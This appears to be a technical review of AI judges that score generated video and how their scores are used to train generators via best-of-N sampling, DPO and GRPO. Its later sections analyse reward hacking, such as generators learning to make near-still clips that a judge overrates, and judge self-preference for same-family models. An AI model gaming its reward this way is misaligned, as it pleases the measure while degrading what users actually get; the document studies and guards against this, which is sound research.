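A result in RewardVerse suggests that a judge could rival others on some measures by rewarding visual polish. RewardVerse tested Q-Scorer, an image-quality model that scores each frame without comparing it to the others. It averaged the frame scores and used that average as the rating for every quality, including "logic", which covers the continuity of time, space and action between shots. Q-Scorer's Pearson correlation (PLCC) with human ratings of logic was 0.59, compared with 0.37 for VideoScore2 and 0.47 for UnifiedReward.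 But its rank correlation was 0.34, slightly below VideoScore2's 0.37.

This is probably because generators that make sharper pictures also tend to make more coherent videos. A judge that responds mainly to sharpness can therefore agree with people about continuity, and an ordinary benchmark will not expose the problem. This doesn't show that VideoScore2 or any other trained video judge works this way. To find out, researchers could sharpen a clip or adjust its colours without changing what happens in it, then check whether its scores for physics or prompt matching rise.

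Judges of written answers may favour longer ones, so the text-answer benchmark described earlier includes only pairs of answers whose lengths differ by less than 25%. Judges of generated video have no written answers to compare, but their training can still favour long rationales. DeScore, for example, rewards them whether or not the extra text makes the score more accurate.

### Favouring a generator or a model family

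In tests on text, language models have tended to favour their own answers and those of closely related models. Wei and colleagues argue in UniVBench that this bias is unlikely to affect their results, because their judge is a language model and the video generators it scores differ from it in design and training data, but they did not test this.

In one of the benchmark's tasks, describing a video in words, Seed 1.6 was both the judge and one of the models being judged. It gave itself 42.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 54.1%. These scores don't rule out self-preference, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had also written the first drafts of the reference captions, which human annotators then checked and corrected. Gemini's descriptions may have scored well because they resembled its own earlier text, and that advantage could have outweighed any preference Seed had for its own descriptions.

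For text-to-video generation, the same judge gave its highest average score to Seedance 1.0 Pro, also a ByteDance product, which scored 77.9% to Wan 2.2's 74.9%. Seedance may be better, and its largest leads were on lighting and action. The judge could also be biased toward Seedance despite their different designs, since ByteDance may use similar data or standards for both kinds of model. Different designs will also become a weaker argument against such bias as single models learn both to interpret and to generate video, the kind of system UniVBench was built to test.

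Ogata and colleagues suspect self-preference in their own results, because their Gemini judge rated Gemini 3 Pro's edits highly given how much its cuts overlapped with those of professionals. However, the judge gave GPT-5 a higher win rate than Gemini 3 Pro, 77.8% against 72.8%, for a similar degree of overlap. Gemini 2.5 Pro won only 28.3% of its comparisons, slightly less than GPT-5-mini, so any preference for Gemini models doesn't extend to all of them.

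VibeVideoBench found mixed evidence that judges favor models from their own family. The judges overrated the videos of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was part of one panel, but underrated those of Gemini 3.8 Flash, although Gemini models formed the other two panels. Missing soundtracks may explain the first result better than self-preference does. All three of these studies used general models that were only prompted to judge, so they provide little evidence about family preference in trained video judges.

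Researchers need human ratings and at least two judges from different companies to tell whether a judge favours a generator because the same company made both. Suppose Seed overrates Seedance by six points and Wan by one, compared with human ratings, while Gemini overrates them by five and one. Seed then favours Seedance over Wan by five points, and Gemini favours it by four. Four of Seed's five points would be a bias that both judges share, perhaps towards Seedance's style, and only one could come from Seed and Seedance having the same maker.

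## How are the judges used to improve video generators?

Developers use a judge's verdicts in three main ways. They can generate several videos for a prompt and keep the one the judge rates highest, which leaves the generator unchanged. They can also train the generator, either on pairs of videos the judge has ranked or by reinforcement learning on the judge's scores for the generator's latest videos.

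Most current generators turn random noise into video. As Li and colleagues describe, they work on a compressed representation of the clip, which is a long list of numbers. The generator starts with random numbers and adjusts them step by step until they represent a clean video, and a decoder then converts them into frames. In a common version called flow matching, a neural network predicts the direction in which the numbers should move:

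next state = current state + predicted direction × step size.

The same prompt and starting noise always produce the same video, so a developer changes the noise to get several candidates for one prompt.

### Choosing the best of several videos

In best-of-N sampling, the judge only has to identify the best candidate, so its scoring scale and any mistakes in ranking the discarded videos don't matter. A judge that only compares pairs can find the best candidate through a knockout. With five candidates, this takes four comparisons, or eight if the developer presents each pair in both orders.

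A simple model shows how much the developer can gain. If quality and the judge's scores both follow bell curves, the expected improvement over a random candidate is

gain = r × m × s.

Here s is the standard deviation of quality among videos for one prompt, r is the correlation between the judge's scores and quality among those videos, and m depends on the number of candidates. The value of m is 1.16 for five candidates, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. With five candidates, the gain is 1.16 standard deviations for a perfect judge and 0.58 for a judge with a correlation of 0.5. Generating 100 candidates instead of five only about doubles the gain.

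He and colleagues tested VideoScore2 this way with 500 prompts and six generators. Each generator made five videos per prompt, and the team compared VideoScore2's picks with random ones. They chose generators of moderate or poor quality to make the effect easier to see. The table shows the average of five scores from VBench, an automatic benchmark that relies largely on other neural networks, on a scale of 0 to 100:

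| Generator | Random video | VideoScore2's choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaVie-base | 82.85 | 83.07 | 0.22 |
| AnimateDiff | 81.97 | 83.15 | 1.18 |
| VideoCrafter1 | 80.03 | 80.63 | 0.60 |
| ModelScope | 78.75 | 79.70 | 0.95 |
| ZeroScope | 76.36 | 77.84 | 1.48 |
| LVDM | 75.33 | 76.26 | 0.93 |

The gains are small but consistent, with 27 of the 30 individual scores rising. VideoScore2's correlation with human scores is about 0.60 on its own test set. It is probably lower among five videos from the same generator, which would limit the gain.

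Three of the five VBench scores measure stability: whether the subject and the background stay the same, and whether motion is smooth. A clip with little movement can do well on all three. AnimateDiff's stability scores rose by 1.3 to 3.0 points, while its scores for aesthetics and image quality fell slightly. VideoScore2 may have picked either better videos or calmer ones. VBench also measures how much movement a clip contains, which could help distinguish the two, but that score was not among the five.

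### Training on preferred and rejected pairs

Best-of-N sampling multiplies the compute needed for every video a user requests. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the extra compute during training instead. The generator makes several videos for each prompt, the judge picks a better and a worse one, and training makes the generator more likely to produce videos like the better one.

For a flow-matching generator, developers mix each finished video with noise and have the generator predict the direction back to the clean video. They compare its error with that of a frozen copy of the generator from before training:

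improvement = frozen copy's error − generator's error

loss = −ln σ(β × [improvement on preferred video − improvement on rejected video]).

This loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, with β setting the strength of the comparison. At the start, the generator and its copy are identical, so both improvements are zero and the loss is 0.69. If the generator's reconstruction improves more on the preferred video than on the rejected one, and β times the difference reaches 1, the loss falls to 0.31. The loss can also fall when the generator gets worse at reconstructing both videos, as long as it gets worse faster on the rejected one.

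DPO needs only the order of two videos. Scores of 4.9 and 1.2 produce the same training pair as 3.1 and 3.0, so a judge that scores too high or bunches its scores together does no harm as long as the order is right. A wrong order trains the generator toward the worse video at full strength. If a judge orders 75% of pairs correctly and its mistakes are random, the wrong quarter of the pairs cancels out a correct quarter, leaving about half the training signal that a perfect judge would give. Consistent mistakes, such as always ranking the brighter clip higher, don't cancel out.

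The developer can reduce mistakes by dropping pairs with similar scores, which judges most often got wrong on VibeVideoBench. A slow reasoning judge is also practical here because it can score the videos in batches before each round of training.

### Reinforcement learning on new videos

GRPO samples each new group of videos from the latest version of the generator, so the judge always scores the generator's current output.

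GRPO needs to know how probable each output was, and how an update would change that probability. A generator that moves in a fixed direction at every step doesn't provide this. Flow-GRPO, the method that Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, credit with first applying GRPO successfully to visual generators, adds a little random noise at every step. In simplified form, the log-probability of a step is then

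ln p = −(actual change − predicted change)² / (2 × noise variance) + constant.

Suppose the network predicts that one number in the representation should rise by 0.10, but the added noise makes it rise by 0.13. Training then moves the prediction towards 0.13 if the finished video scores above the group's average, and away from 0.13 if it scores below. Over many videos, the generator learns to make the changes that tend to lead to high scores.

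The judge scores only the finished video, and every generation step receives the same credit. Early steps settle the overall layout and later ones fill in detail, so a blurred face can lower the reward for early steps that produced a good layout. Some newer methods estimate the finished result at each step and reward the step for the change in score. This feedback is more precise, but the judge has to score many more images or videos, which takes a lot of compute when it writes a rationale each time.

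GRPO needs a score for every video. A judge that only chooses between two videos is awkward to use, since a group of 24 contains 276 possible pairs. It still does no harm if the judge is equally lenient toward every video, and doubling every score in a group changes nothing. Unlike in DPO, however, the relative spacing of the scores matters.

### What happens when scores tie

The table gives invented scores for four videos from one prompt, along with the advantages GRPO would calculate from them:

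| Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 3.6, 3.9, 4.1, 4.4 | −1.37, −0.34, 0.34, 1.37 |
| The same scores, rounded: 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3.6, 3.9, 4.1, 4.6 | −1.24, −0.41, 0.14, 1.51 |
| The same scores, rounded: 4, 4, 4, 5 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 4.00, 4.00, 4.01, 4.01 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |

In group-based reinforcement learning, if the judge gives all four videos in a group a 4, the scores provide no training signal and the computation spent generating the videos is wasted. A tie is less wasteful in best-of-N sampling, which picks one of the tied videos at random, and in DPO, which can skip the pair.

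A partial tie distorts the update. When the rounded scores are 4, 4, 4 and 5, GRPO discourages the third video as strongly as the first, even though the third video's unrounded score is above average.

Decimal scores prevent ties, but a tiny gap between them can affect training as much as a large one. In the last row, a gap of 0.01 produces the same advantages as scores of 2, 2, 4 and 4 would. If the gap is only noise in the judge's output, the generator learns from it as if it were a large difference in quality. A readout that breaks ties therefore helps only if it usually breaks them in the right direction.

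Larger groups of videos are less likely to get identical scores. If a judge gives 80% of a generator's videos a 4 and the rest a 5, all the scores will match in 41% of groups of four, but in only 0.5% of groups of 24. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes two other remedies. SuperFlow generates more samples for prompts whose scores vary widely and fewer for the rest. VGPO adds a term based on the absolute value of the reward, so that the signal doesn't vanish when all the rewards are similar.

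### DeScore as a reward

Wang and colleagues used DeScore to train Wan-2.1-1.3B, a small open video generator, by both training routes. They used 10,000 prompts from the set behind DeScore's own training videos. For DPO, they built pairs from DeScore's scores on the generator's videos and periodically replaced them during training. The table shows the VBench results on a scale of 0 to 1:

| | Before training | After DPO | After GRPO |
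|---|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | 0.951 | 0.969 | 0.969 |
| Background consistency | 0.961 | 0.972 | 0.973 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.547 | 0.615 | 0.645 |
| Image quality | 0.669 | 0.700 | 0.706 |
| Amount of movement | 0.527 | 0.542 | 0.541 |

All five scores rose with both GRPO and DPO. The amount of movement also rose slightly, so the generator did not become more consistent simply by making videos with less movement. GRPO did better than DPO on aesthetics, but the two were otherwise almost equal.

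DeScore mainly judges whether a video matches its prompt, which none of these five scores measures directly. The large gain in aesthetics may come from DeScore's instructions, which include visual quality under "style", or from prompts that specify soft lighting and cinematic shots. Wang and colleagues show examples in which the trained generators follow the prompt more closely, but they give no score for this.

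The DeScore paper also doesn't include a comparison with the same generator trained using another reward model, such as VideoReward. Its results show that DeScore works as a reward, but not that its rationales make it a better one. The gains are in VBench scores, which also come from models rather than people. Showing people pairs of videos without telling them which generator made each one would be a stronger test.

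### A small model that copies the judge's scores

Such blinded comparisons appear to be rare for generators trained with reasoning judges. *ROBOALIGN-R1* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a small one for a generator that predicts a robot's camera footage as the robot acts. The generator produces video as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model produces text, instead of starting from noise. It already samples tokens randomly, so GRPO works without the added noise that flow matching requires.

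The team first trained an eight-billion-parameter judge on 10,000 pairs of instructions and videos. About half the videos came from generators, and most of the others were real recordings that the team had spoiled, for example by shuffling frames. The judge writes out its reasoning, then scores six qualities, including whether the robot completes its task and whether contact between objects looks realistic. The maximum total score is 10.

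This judge takes about 2.8 seconds per video, so scoring 10,000 videos one after another would take nearly eight hours. The team therefore trained a model with only 98 million parameters to reproduce the judge's six scores without generating any text. The small model takes about 0.02 seconds per video, or just over three minutes for 10,000. During GRPO, the team regularly had the large judge score new videos and used those scores to update the small model. The generator reached 8.52 out of 10 with these updates, compared with 8.09 without them.

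The large judge gave those scores, so they partly measure how well the generator learned to please it. In the blinded study, people compared the finished system's videos with those of three other systems:

| Compared with | RoboAlign-R1 preferred | Tie | Other system preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| iVideoGPT | 66.7% | 10.0% | 23.3% |
| Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, adapted to robot video | 62.0% | 12.7% | 25.3% |
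| RLVR-World | 59.3% | 14.0% | 26.7% |

All the percentages are consistent with 150 ratings per comparison, which would give each win rate a margin of error of about eight points. RLVR-World is the most informative comparison because it was also trained by reinforcement learning, but with rewards for low-level similarity to real footage. RoboAlign-R1's lead over it was the smallest of the three. The systems also differ in other ways. For example, RoboAlign-R1 includes a separate technique for keeping long videos stable. The human raters did not compare the same generator trained with and without the judge's scores, so the study doesn't show how much the judge contributed.

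### A simpler reward for human movement

HuDA, a reward that involves no written reasoning about the video, has also led to improvements that people can see. Ashutosh, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human detectors are surprisingly powerful reward models*, designed it for clips of people moving, where generators often add a limb or bend a knee the wrong way. It combines existing models without any further training:

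reward = detection score + 0.5 × prompt score.

The detection score uses an ordinary object detector, which gives the probability that each frame contains a person. The software adds these probabilities over every run of six consecutive frames and keeps the lowest total. Suppose the probability is 0.98 throughout a 53-frame clip, except for six frames in the middle of a backflip, where it falls to 0.60. The score is then 3.6 instead of 5.88, while an average over the whole clip would fall only from 0.98 to 0.94.

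A generator could earn a perfect detection score by showing someone who never jumps, so the prompt score checks whether the video shows the requested action. A language model splits the action into five phases, and another model measures how well a frame from each part of the video matches its phase.

HuDA picked the video that people preferred 77.4% of the time. A detector trained to find human anomalies reached 72.7%, and a general multimodal model reached 55.0%, not far above guessing. But the general model only answered yes or no to whether the person looked abnormal, with its probability of "no" used as the score, so this comparison is weak evidence about trained judges that write rationales.

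Ashutosh and colleagues then used HuDA to train two sizes of Wan 2.1 with GRPO, generating 24 videos per prompt. To save computation, the videos had fewer frames, a lower resolution and 16 generation steps instead of the usual 50, so the reward model scored rougher clips than users would see. Training took 12 hours on 32 A100 GPUs. People preferred the trained generator's videos to the original's 73% of the time.

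HuDA covers a much narrower range of faults than VideoScore2 or DeScore, although the team reports that training with it also improved videos of animals and of people handling objects. No one appears to have trained one copy of a generator with HuDA and another with a reasoning judge, then asked people to compare the videos. Until someone does, HuDA's win rate is a reason to try a simple reward first when developers already know which fault they want to fix.

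### Using the critique as well as the score

In all of these experiments, the generator learns only from numerical scores or rankings of two videos. A judge's written rationale can affect the score, but the generator never receives the text. For example, if a judge writes that a flame fails to go out and gives the video a 2, the update uses only the 2.

*RationalRewards* describes a way to use the text directly, though so far only with images. The judge critiques a finished image, scores it from 1 to 4 on up to four qualities and suggests a better prompt. If any score is below 3, the generator tries again with the revised prompt. The same judge can also supply scores for reinforcement learning, so the paper compares the two uses on two image editors:

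| Method | FLUX.1 Kontext, ImgEdit (out of 5) | FLUX.1 Kontext, GEdit (out of 10) | Qwen-Image-Edit, ImgEdit (out of 5) | Qwen-Image-Edit, GEdit (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original editor | 3.52 | 6.51 | 4.27 | 7.56 |
| Reinforcement learning with EditReward, which gives only a score | 3.66 | 6.88 | 4.25 | 7.77 |
| Reinforcement learning with RationalRewards | 3.84 | 7.37 | 4.38 | 8.29 |
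| Prompts revised using critiques | 4.01 | 7.23 | 4.43 | 8.33 |

Revising prompts did better than reinforcement learning in three of the four columns, but the paper is inconsistent about what the last row measures. The abstract presents prompt revision as an alternative that needs no training, while the discussion of the ImgEdit results describes it as an addition to editors already trained by reinforcement learning. If the discussion is right, the last row shows the two methods combined.

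Part of the benefit also comes from a more detailed prompt, even one written without a critique of the image. On PICA-Bench, which tests whether edits look physically realistic, FLUX.1 Kontext scored 41.1 with the original prompts, 45.3 when a model rewrote them in advance and 48.1 when critiques guided the revision. More than half of the gain therefore didn't require a critique. For Qwen-Image-Edit, the three scores were 49.7, 51.0 and 55.7, so most of the gain depended on the critique.

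RationalRewards also worked well as a reward model for text-to-image generation. Before training, FLUX.1-dev averaged 61.0 over the ten categories of one benchmark. It averaged 60.1 after training with a reward model that gives only a number, 64.6 with a general model four times the size of RationalRewards, and 67.9 with RationalRewards. (The paper reports an overall score of 70.3 for RationalRewards, which is higher than the average of its categories.) The general model can also reason in words, so its lower result suggests that training on human preferences matters. A version of RationalRewards trained on the same preferences to give only scores would show how much the reasoning adds.

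Critiquing an image takes about 0.4 seconds, compared with 384 GPU-hours to train one generator by reinforcement learning. The 0.4 seconds doesn't include generating the second image, and with video, regenerating the clip would probably take most of the time. Revising the prompt also works only if the generator can already produce what the new prompt describes. A clearer prompt might get a generator to include a missing action, but it is less likely to stop a hand from merging into a cup.

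The accuracy of the rationale matters more in a revision loop than on the other routes, because the generator revises the video based on the rationale. In training, a false remark does no damage if the score is still right. In a revision loop, a judge that wrongly reports a blurred face would make the generator replace a good video, and one that wrongly reports that the flame went out would leave the real fault in place.

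## Do video generators learn to exploit the judge?

Video generators can learn to exploit the judge. For example, if a judge slightly overrates still clips, a generator trained on its scores can learn to make video that barely moves. The same bias does little harm when developers use the judge only to rank generators. In their survey of GRPO for generators, Liu and colleagues consider reward models for images and video more vulnerable to this kind of exploitation than those for text.

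### What a fixed test set misses

Suppose that people give moving clips 3.5 out of 5 on average and nearly still ones 2.5, while a judge gives them 3.5 and 4.5. People always prefer the moving clip and the judge always prefers the still one. When both clips move, or both are still, the judge picks the right one 80% of the time. The table follows an invented generator through training on this judge's scores:

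| Videos | Share of still clips | Judge's average | People's average | Judge's accuracy on random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | 1% | 3.51 | 3.49 | 78% |
| Generator before training | 5% | 3.55 | 3.45 | 72% |
| Halfway through | 50% | 4.00 | 3.00 | 40% |
| After training | 95% | 4.45 | 2.55 | 72% |

Only about 2% of pairs in the test set contain one still and one moving clip, so the fault lowers the judge's accuracy by less than two points. During training, the judge's average score rises by 0.9 while the average human score falls by 0.9.

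The judge's accuracy recovers by the end of training because almost all the generator's clips are now motionless, which leaves few pairs of one motionless and one moving clip for the judge to get wrong. A developer who tested the judge only on the finished generator's videos would therefore miss the problem too. Comparing those videos with ones from before training would expose it.

Random errors in a judge's scores largely cancel out over many updates. But if the judge consistently overrates clips with little motion, those clips keep scoring above their group's average, and GRPO keeps making the generator more likely to produce them.

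### Videos that stop moving

*McSc* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a strong negative correlation between how much a video moves and its score for static visual quality, probably because movement gives a generator more chances to blur or deform things. A generator can then raise its overall score by making videos with less movement.

They show this with VideoCrafter2, an open generator, and VideoDPO, an earlier way of training on preferred and rejected pairs. The table gives VBench scores out of 100, including those for their own method, McSc:

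| Training | Amount of movement | Smoothness | Subject consistency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.50 | 97.73 | 96.85 | 80.44 |
| VideoDPO | 32.64 | 92.18 | 95.69 | 81.93 |
| McSc, corrected for object motion | 40.57 | 96.07 | 96.04 | 83.15 |
| McSc, corrected for camera motion | 38.65 | 95.33 | 96.79 | 82.81 |
| McSc, corrected for both | 43.26 | 97.88 | 97.24 | 83.97 |

VideoDPO raised the total score but cut movement by almost a quarter. Smoothness and consistency also fell. Still clips usually score well on both, so VideoDPO must have done more than reduce movement. It appears to have ranked the videos with an automatic measure called OmniScore, so this case does not show that judges that write out their reasoning have the same effect.

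McSc uses a reasoning judge, which Yang and colleagues built from Qwen2-VL-7B. They first trained it with GRPO to assess one quality at a time. An answer earned one point for the right format, one for matching the human label, and one if the same model, given the video, judged that the reasoning supported the answer. The last point discouraged contradictions, but a model that misreads a frame may well misread it again when it checks. In a second stage, they trained the judge to compare two videos quality by quality before choosing one.

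To train the generator, the team pairs the judge's highest- and lowest-scoring videos for each prompt. Ordinary DPO gives both videos the same weight. McSc changes the weights according to how much each one moves:

weight of preferred video = 0.5 + σ(d)

weight of rejected video = 2 − weight of preferred video.

Here d is the preferred video's motion score minus the rejected video's, summed over object and camera motion. If the total scores are equal, both weights are 1. If the preferred video scores two points lower, its weight falls to 0.62, so the generator learns less from it. But the rejected video's weight rises to 1.38, which pushes the generator harder away from the video with more motion and seems to work against the purpose of the correction.

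The generator kept its movement. Part of the improvement over VideoDPO could come from the new judge rather than the new weights, since McSc changed both. The last three rows of the table are better evidence that the weights helped, because correcting for both kinds of motion preserved more movement than correcting for either one alone. In a comparison of 100 groups of videos, people also preferred McSc's videos to VideoDPO's, overall and for their motion.

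Rewards that measure geometry can freeze a scene more directly. Two earlier methods, World-R1 and VideoGPA, reconstruct each clip as a rigid three-dimensional scene and reward a close match between the reconstruction and the frames. A running cat does not fit into a rigid scene, so its movement counts as an error. *Stream4D* (Ban, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a generator can get a higher reward by freezing everything except the camera. In the generators it studies, which produce video in successive chunks, a still opening makes it easy for the rest of the clip to stay still.

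Their own reward uses a reconstruction that can change over time. This no longer treats movement as an error, but clips with less movement are still slightly easier to reconstruct, so the team added a reward for motion:

motion reward = exp(−(m − m₀)² / (2w²)) × smoothness × rigidity.

Here m is the clip's movement, m₀ is the median movement for the original generator, and w sets how quickly the reward falls on either side of m₀. Rewarding as much movement as possible would have replaced one shortcut with another. The smoothness and rigidity factors lower the reward for jitter and for neighbouring points that move in conflicting directions, so the generator gains little by shaking or tearing the picture.

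The table shows results for LongLive, a generator of ten-second clips, on 500 prompts that call for prominent motion. The first two columns come from Gemini 3.5 Flash and the third from VideoReward. Wins are counted against the generator as it was before training.

| Reward used in training | Motion preserved (0 to 1) | Wins on consistency | Wins according to VideoReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-R1 | 0.50 | 54.0% | 78.2% |
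| VideoGPA | 0.31 | 32.9% | 57.9% |
| Stream4D | 0.71 | 74.2% | 84.4% |

Ban and colleagues required a video to keep its motion to win on consistency, so a frozen clip could not win by being stable. VideoReward, which has no such rule, scored the World-R1 generator's videos above the original generator's 78.2% of the time, and 67.6% of the time on motion quality alone, although much of the motion had gone, according to Gemini's assessment. A developer who checked only VideoReward's scores would have concluded that the training had worked.

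The freezing did not occur with Self-Forcing, a generator of five-second clips, where World-R1 preserved as much motion as Stream4D (0.83 for both). The training rewards relied mainly on reconstruction software rather than a video judge. The experiment shows that generators exploit a reward that favours stillness, but it does not show how many reasoning judges give such a reward.

### Damage to what the judge does not score

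A generator can also improve on the quality that developers reward while getting worse at something else. *RewardVerse* includes a test of this with Wan-2.2-A14B, an open video generator. Its developers trained one copy on VideoReward's scores and another on RewardVerse's, using the same GRPO settings and rewarding only visual quality. They then measured several other qualities with VBench, on a scale of 0 to 1:

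| | Before training | Trained on VideoReward | Trained on RewardVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality | 0.640 | 0.648 | 0.653 |
| Match to the prompt (three scores) | 0.428 | 0.392 | 0.446 |
| Overall quality (six scores) | 0.808 | 0.804 | 0.809 |
| Subject consistency | 0.898 | 0.881 | 0.894 |
| Human action | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.950 |

Both copies produced better images, but the one trained on VideoReward became worse at following prompts, while the one trained on RewardVerse improved. VideoReward's higher accuracy in judging visual quality on VideoGen-RewardBench (75.6% against 66.0%, without ties) did not make it better at training the generator. Its training on closely related data helps it on that benchmark.

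*RewardVerse* takes the result as a sign that its judge is less prone to reward hacking. The image-quality scores do not really support this, since the copy trained on VideoReward also improved on a separate measure of what it was rewarded for. The damage to other qualities looks more like a side effect of rewarding only one quality. VideoReward has a separate score for matching the prompt, and adding it to the reward might have prevented the decline.

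The comparison is also small, with one training run per judge and test clips of only 17 frames, about a second of video. All three scores for human action are multiples of 0.05, which would fit a test with as few as 20 videos, so the fall from 0.900 to 0.800 could reflect a change in only two videos. The results include no human ratings and no score for the amount of movement, so either copy could have gained image quality by producing video with less movement.

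### Judges that test alike but train differently

*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong et al., 2025) traces some reward hacking to how a judge scores good videos. The plain Bradley-Terry loss requires good videos to score above bad ones but doesn't constrain how good videos score relative to each other. A judge may then give a few good videos very high scores for some irrelevant feature, and a generator can learn to reproduce that feature.

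Suppose four good videos of similar quality score 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 and 7.0. GRPO gives them advantages of −0.66, −0.58, −0.50 and 1.73, so it discourages three good videos and strongly encourages whatever earned the 7.0. If the last video had scored 4.3, the advantages would have been −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

To prevent such spikes, Lian and colleagues add pairs in which both videos are good. If d is the difference between their scores, the loss for such a pair is

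loss = −½ ln σ(d) − ½ ln σ(−d).

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are two points apart, so training brings good videos' scores closer together. The small gaps that remain still affect GRPO training, because GRPO rescales the scores within each group.

The method needs reliable labels for which videos are good. The team asked annotators to pass or fail one video at a time on a single aspect, such as deformed bodies or physical plausibility. In a test, five annotators agreed 77% of the time on these labels but only 55% when choosing between two videos. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.49 for the pass/fail labels and 0.35 for the choices between videos. The team could then pair any passing video with any failing one, even from different prompts.

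They do not treat two failing videos as tied, since one may be much worse than the other. To test this and other choices, they trained several judges and used each to train HunyuanVideo, an open generator, with GRPO. The judges output a number without a rationale.

| Judge's training | Judge's accuracy | Generator's human fidelity | Generator's motion score from VideoReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator before training | | 0.843 | −0.10 |
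| Bradley-Terry loss | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.17 |
| With ties between passing videos | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.33 |
| With ties between failing videos as well | 77.8% | 0.870 | 0.07 |
| With ties between passing videos and a pass-or-fail loss | 78.3% | 0.883 | 0.12 |

The judges' accuracies differ by less than a point, but the generators' motion scores range from 0.07 to 0.33. Accuracy alone would have given a developer almost no basis for choosing between these judges. Lian and colleagues suggest that the pass-or-fail loss did harm by pushing scores towards two values, which made the judge worse at distinguishing videos of similar quality.

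It is less clear that the best judge in the table resists hacking. Human fidelity is an automatic measure of whether people in a video have plausible bodies and keep the same clothes and identity. Adding ties between passing videos raised the identity score from 0.786 to 0.860, but anatomy only from 0.915 to 0.916. The identity gain could come from reduced movement, because a person who moves less is easier to keep consistent. VideoReward's motion score did not penalise clips with less movement in Stream4D's tests. The published scores do not include the amount of movement, which could settle the question.

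Wu and colleagues, who built RewardDance, also found that a judge's accuracy on familiar data was a poor guide to how well a generator performed after training with it. Their four-billion-parameter image judge was less accurate than their two-billion-parameter one on data like its training set, at 65.4% against 69.4%. But the image generator Seedream scored 79.5 for matching prompts after training with the larger judge and 75.3 with the smaller one. Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on unfamiliar data matters more, and the larger judge did lead on that measure, with 71.9% against 69.6%. That measure is also imperfect, because an eight-billion-parameter judge had the same 71.9% accuracy, yet training with it raised Seedream's score to 81.6.

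### Does a varied reward show that training is healthy?

RewardDance makes the strongest claim about preventing reward hacking. Wu and colleagues trained judges with 1 to 26 billion parameters and tracked how much the reward varied as they used each one to train a generator. The variation almost disappeared late in training with the small judges but stayed high with the largest ones. They interpret low variance as a sign that the generator has settled on a narrow set of high-scoring outputs, and describe the high variance with the largest judges as proof of resistance to hacking.

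Reward variance is a weak test of whether a generator has learned to exploit the judge. RewardDance's reward is the probability the judge assigns to "yes", and a probability has less room to vary as its average approaches 1. If the average is a, the variance can't exceed a(1 − a), which is 0.24 for an average of 0.60 but 0.0475 for an average of 0.95. If the plotted rewards are these probabilities, rewards from a small judge that readily gives high scores will vary little even when the videos remain diverse.

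High variance doesn't rule out hacking either. A generator might learn to score 0.9 by oversharpening its landscapes but still score 0.3 for clips of people. Its rewards would vary widely because the trick works on only some prompts. Large random errors in the judge's scores would also keep the variance high.

Human ratings of the trained generators are better evidence. Wu and colleagues had people compare how well videos from Seedance 1.0 matched their prompts before and after training. For text-to-video, the share of comparisons in which the trained version was better, minus the share in which it was worse, rose steadily from +28% with the smallest judge to +49% with the largest.

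Even the smallest judge led to an improvement that people could see, and larger judges helped more. The smaller judges may have helped less because they were less accurate, not because the generator exploited them. The ratings cover only how well the video matches the prompt, and RewardDance leaves motion and aesthetics to future work, so a generator could have improved its prompt match while producing less movement. The results also don't show that written reasoning protects against reward hacking, since RewardDance takes its reward from the answer, which comes before any explanation.

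### Several judges and a human check

*Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge's verdicts with people's at successive stages of training. The generator is a language model that writes Python code for short physics animations, such as a charged particle spiralling up the inside of a dome. Software runs the code to produce a video, and multimodal models answer four to 12 true-or-false questions about it. The code earns a reward only if every answer is "true".

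The team took three precautions against hacking. They asked several questions about each video, which makes it harder to earn the reward by exploiting a weakness in one question. Three models voted on the reward during training, which removes mistakes that only one model makes. A fourth model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, judged the final results. A separate test judge can reveal that a generator has learned to exploit the training judges, unless it shares their weaknesses, which is a real possibility here because one of the training judges, Qwen3-VL, comes from the same family.

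People then checked the videos from a seven-billion-parameter model at each stage:

| Stage | Passed by the judge | Passed by people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 4.4% | 6.1% | 88.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.1% | 15.8% | 88.7% |

The perfect agreement at the start means little, since only 0.2% of the untrained model's attempts produced a playable video. Agreement had already fallen before reinforcement learning began, so the fall is not a sign that the model learned to exploit the reward. The judge was also too strict at both later stages, whereas exploitation should make it too generous.

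When most videos fail, overall agreement between the judge and people can still be high even if the generator is exploiting the judge. After reinforcement learning, a judge that rejected every video would have agreed with people 84% of the time. The share of judge-approved videos that people rejected is a more useful measure, because it should rise if the generator learns to exploit the judge.

The judge's and people's pass rates after fine-tuning seem to cover all attempts. They add up to 10.5%, so the two could have disagreed on at most 10.5% of attempts. The reported disagreement is 11.8%, so it must refer to a different set, probably the playable videos. If so, the published figures imply that people rejected roughly 21% of the videos that the judge passed after fine-tuning and 20% after reinforcement learning. This supports Wang and colleagues' finding of no evidence of reward hacking.

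The study also shows that a reward can mislead when the judge does not see the video. In one version, a language model judged the code without running it. It gave rewards during training that were at least as high as those from the models that watched the videos, but the trained generator did worse in the final test. In a separate check on another model's animations, people rejected 38% of those that the code-reading judge passed, compared with 15% of those passed by a judge that watched the videos.

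A judge that watches the video still makes mistakes. In 19% of the disagreements the team analysed, the important movement took place outside the frame and the judge wrongly reported it as visible. A generator could exploit this by letting a difficult object drift off screen. A model that writes code for simple animations has fewer ways to exploit the judge than an ordinary video generator, which controls every pixel and can change textures, lighting and motion in ways that are hard to notice.

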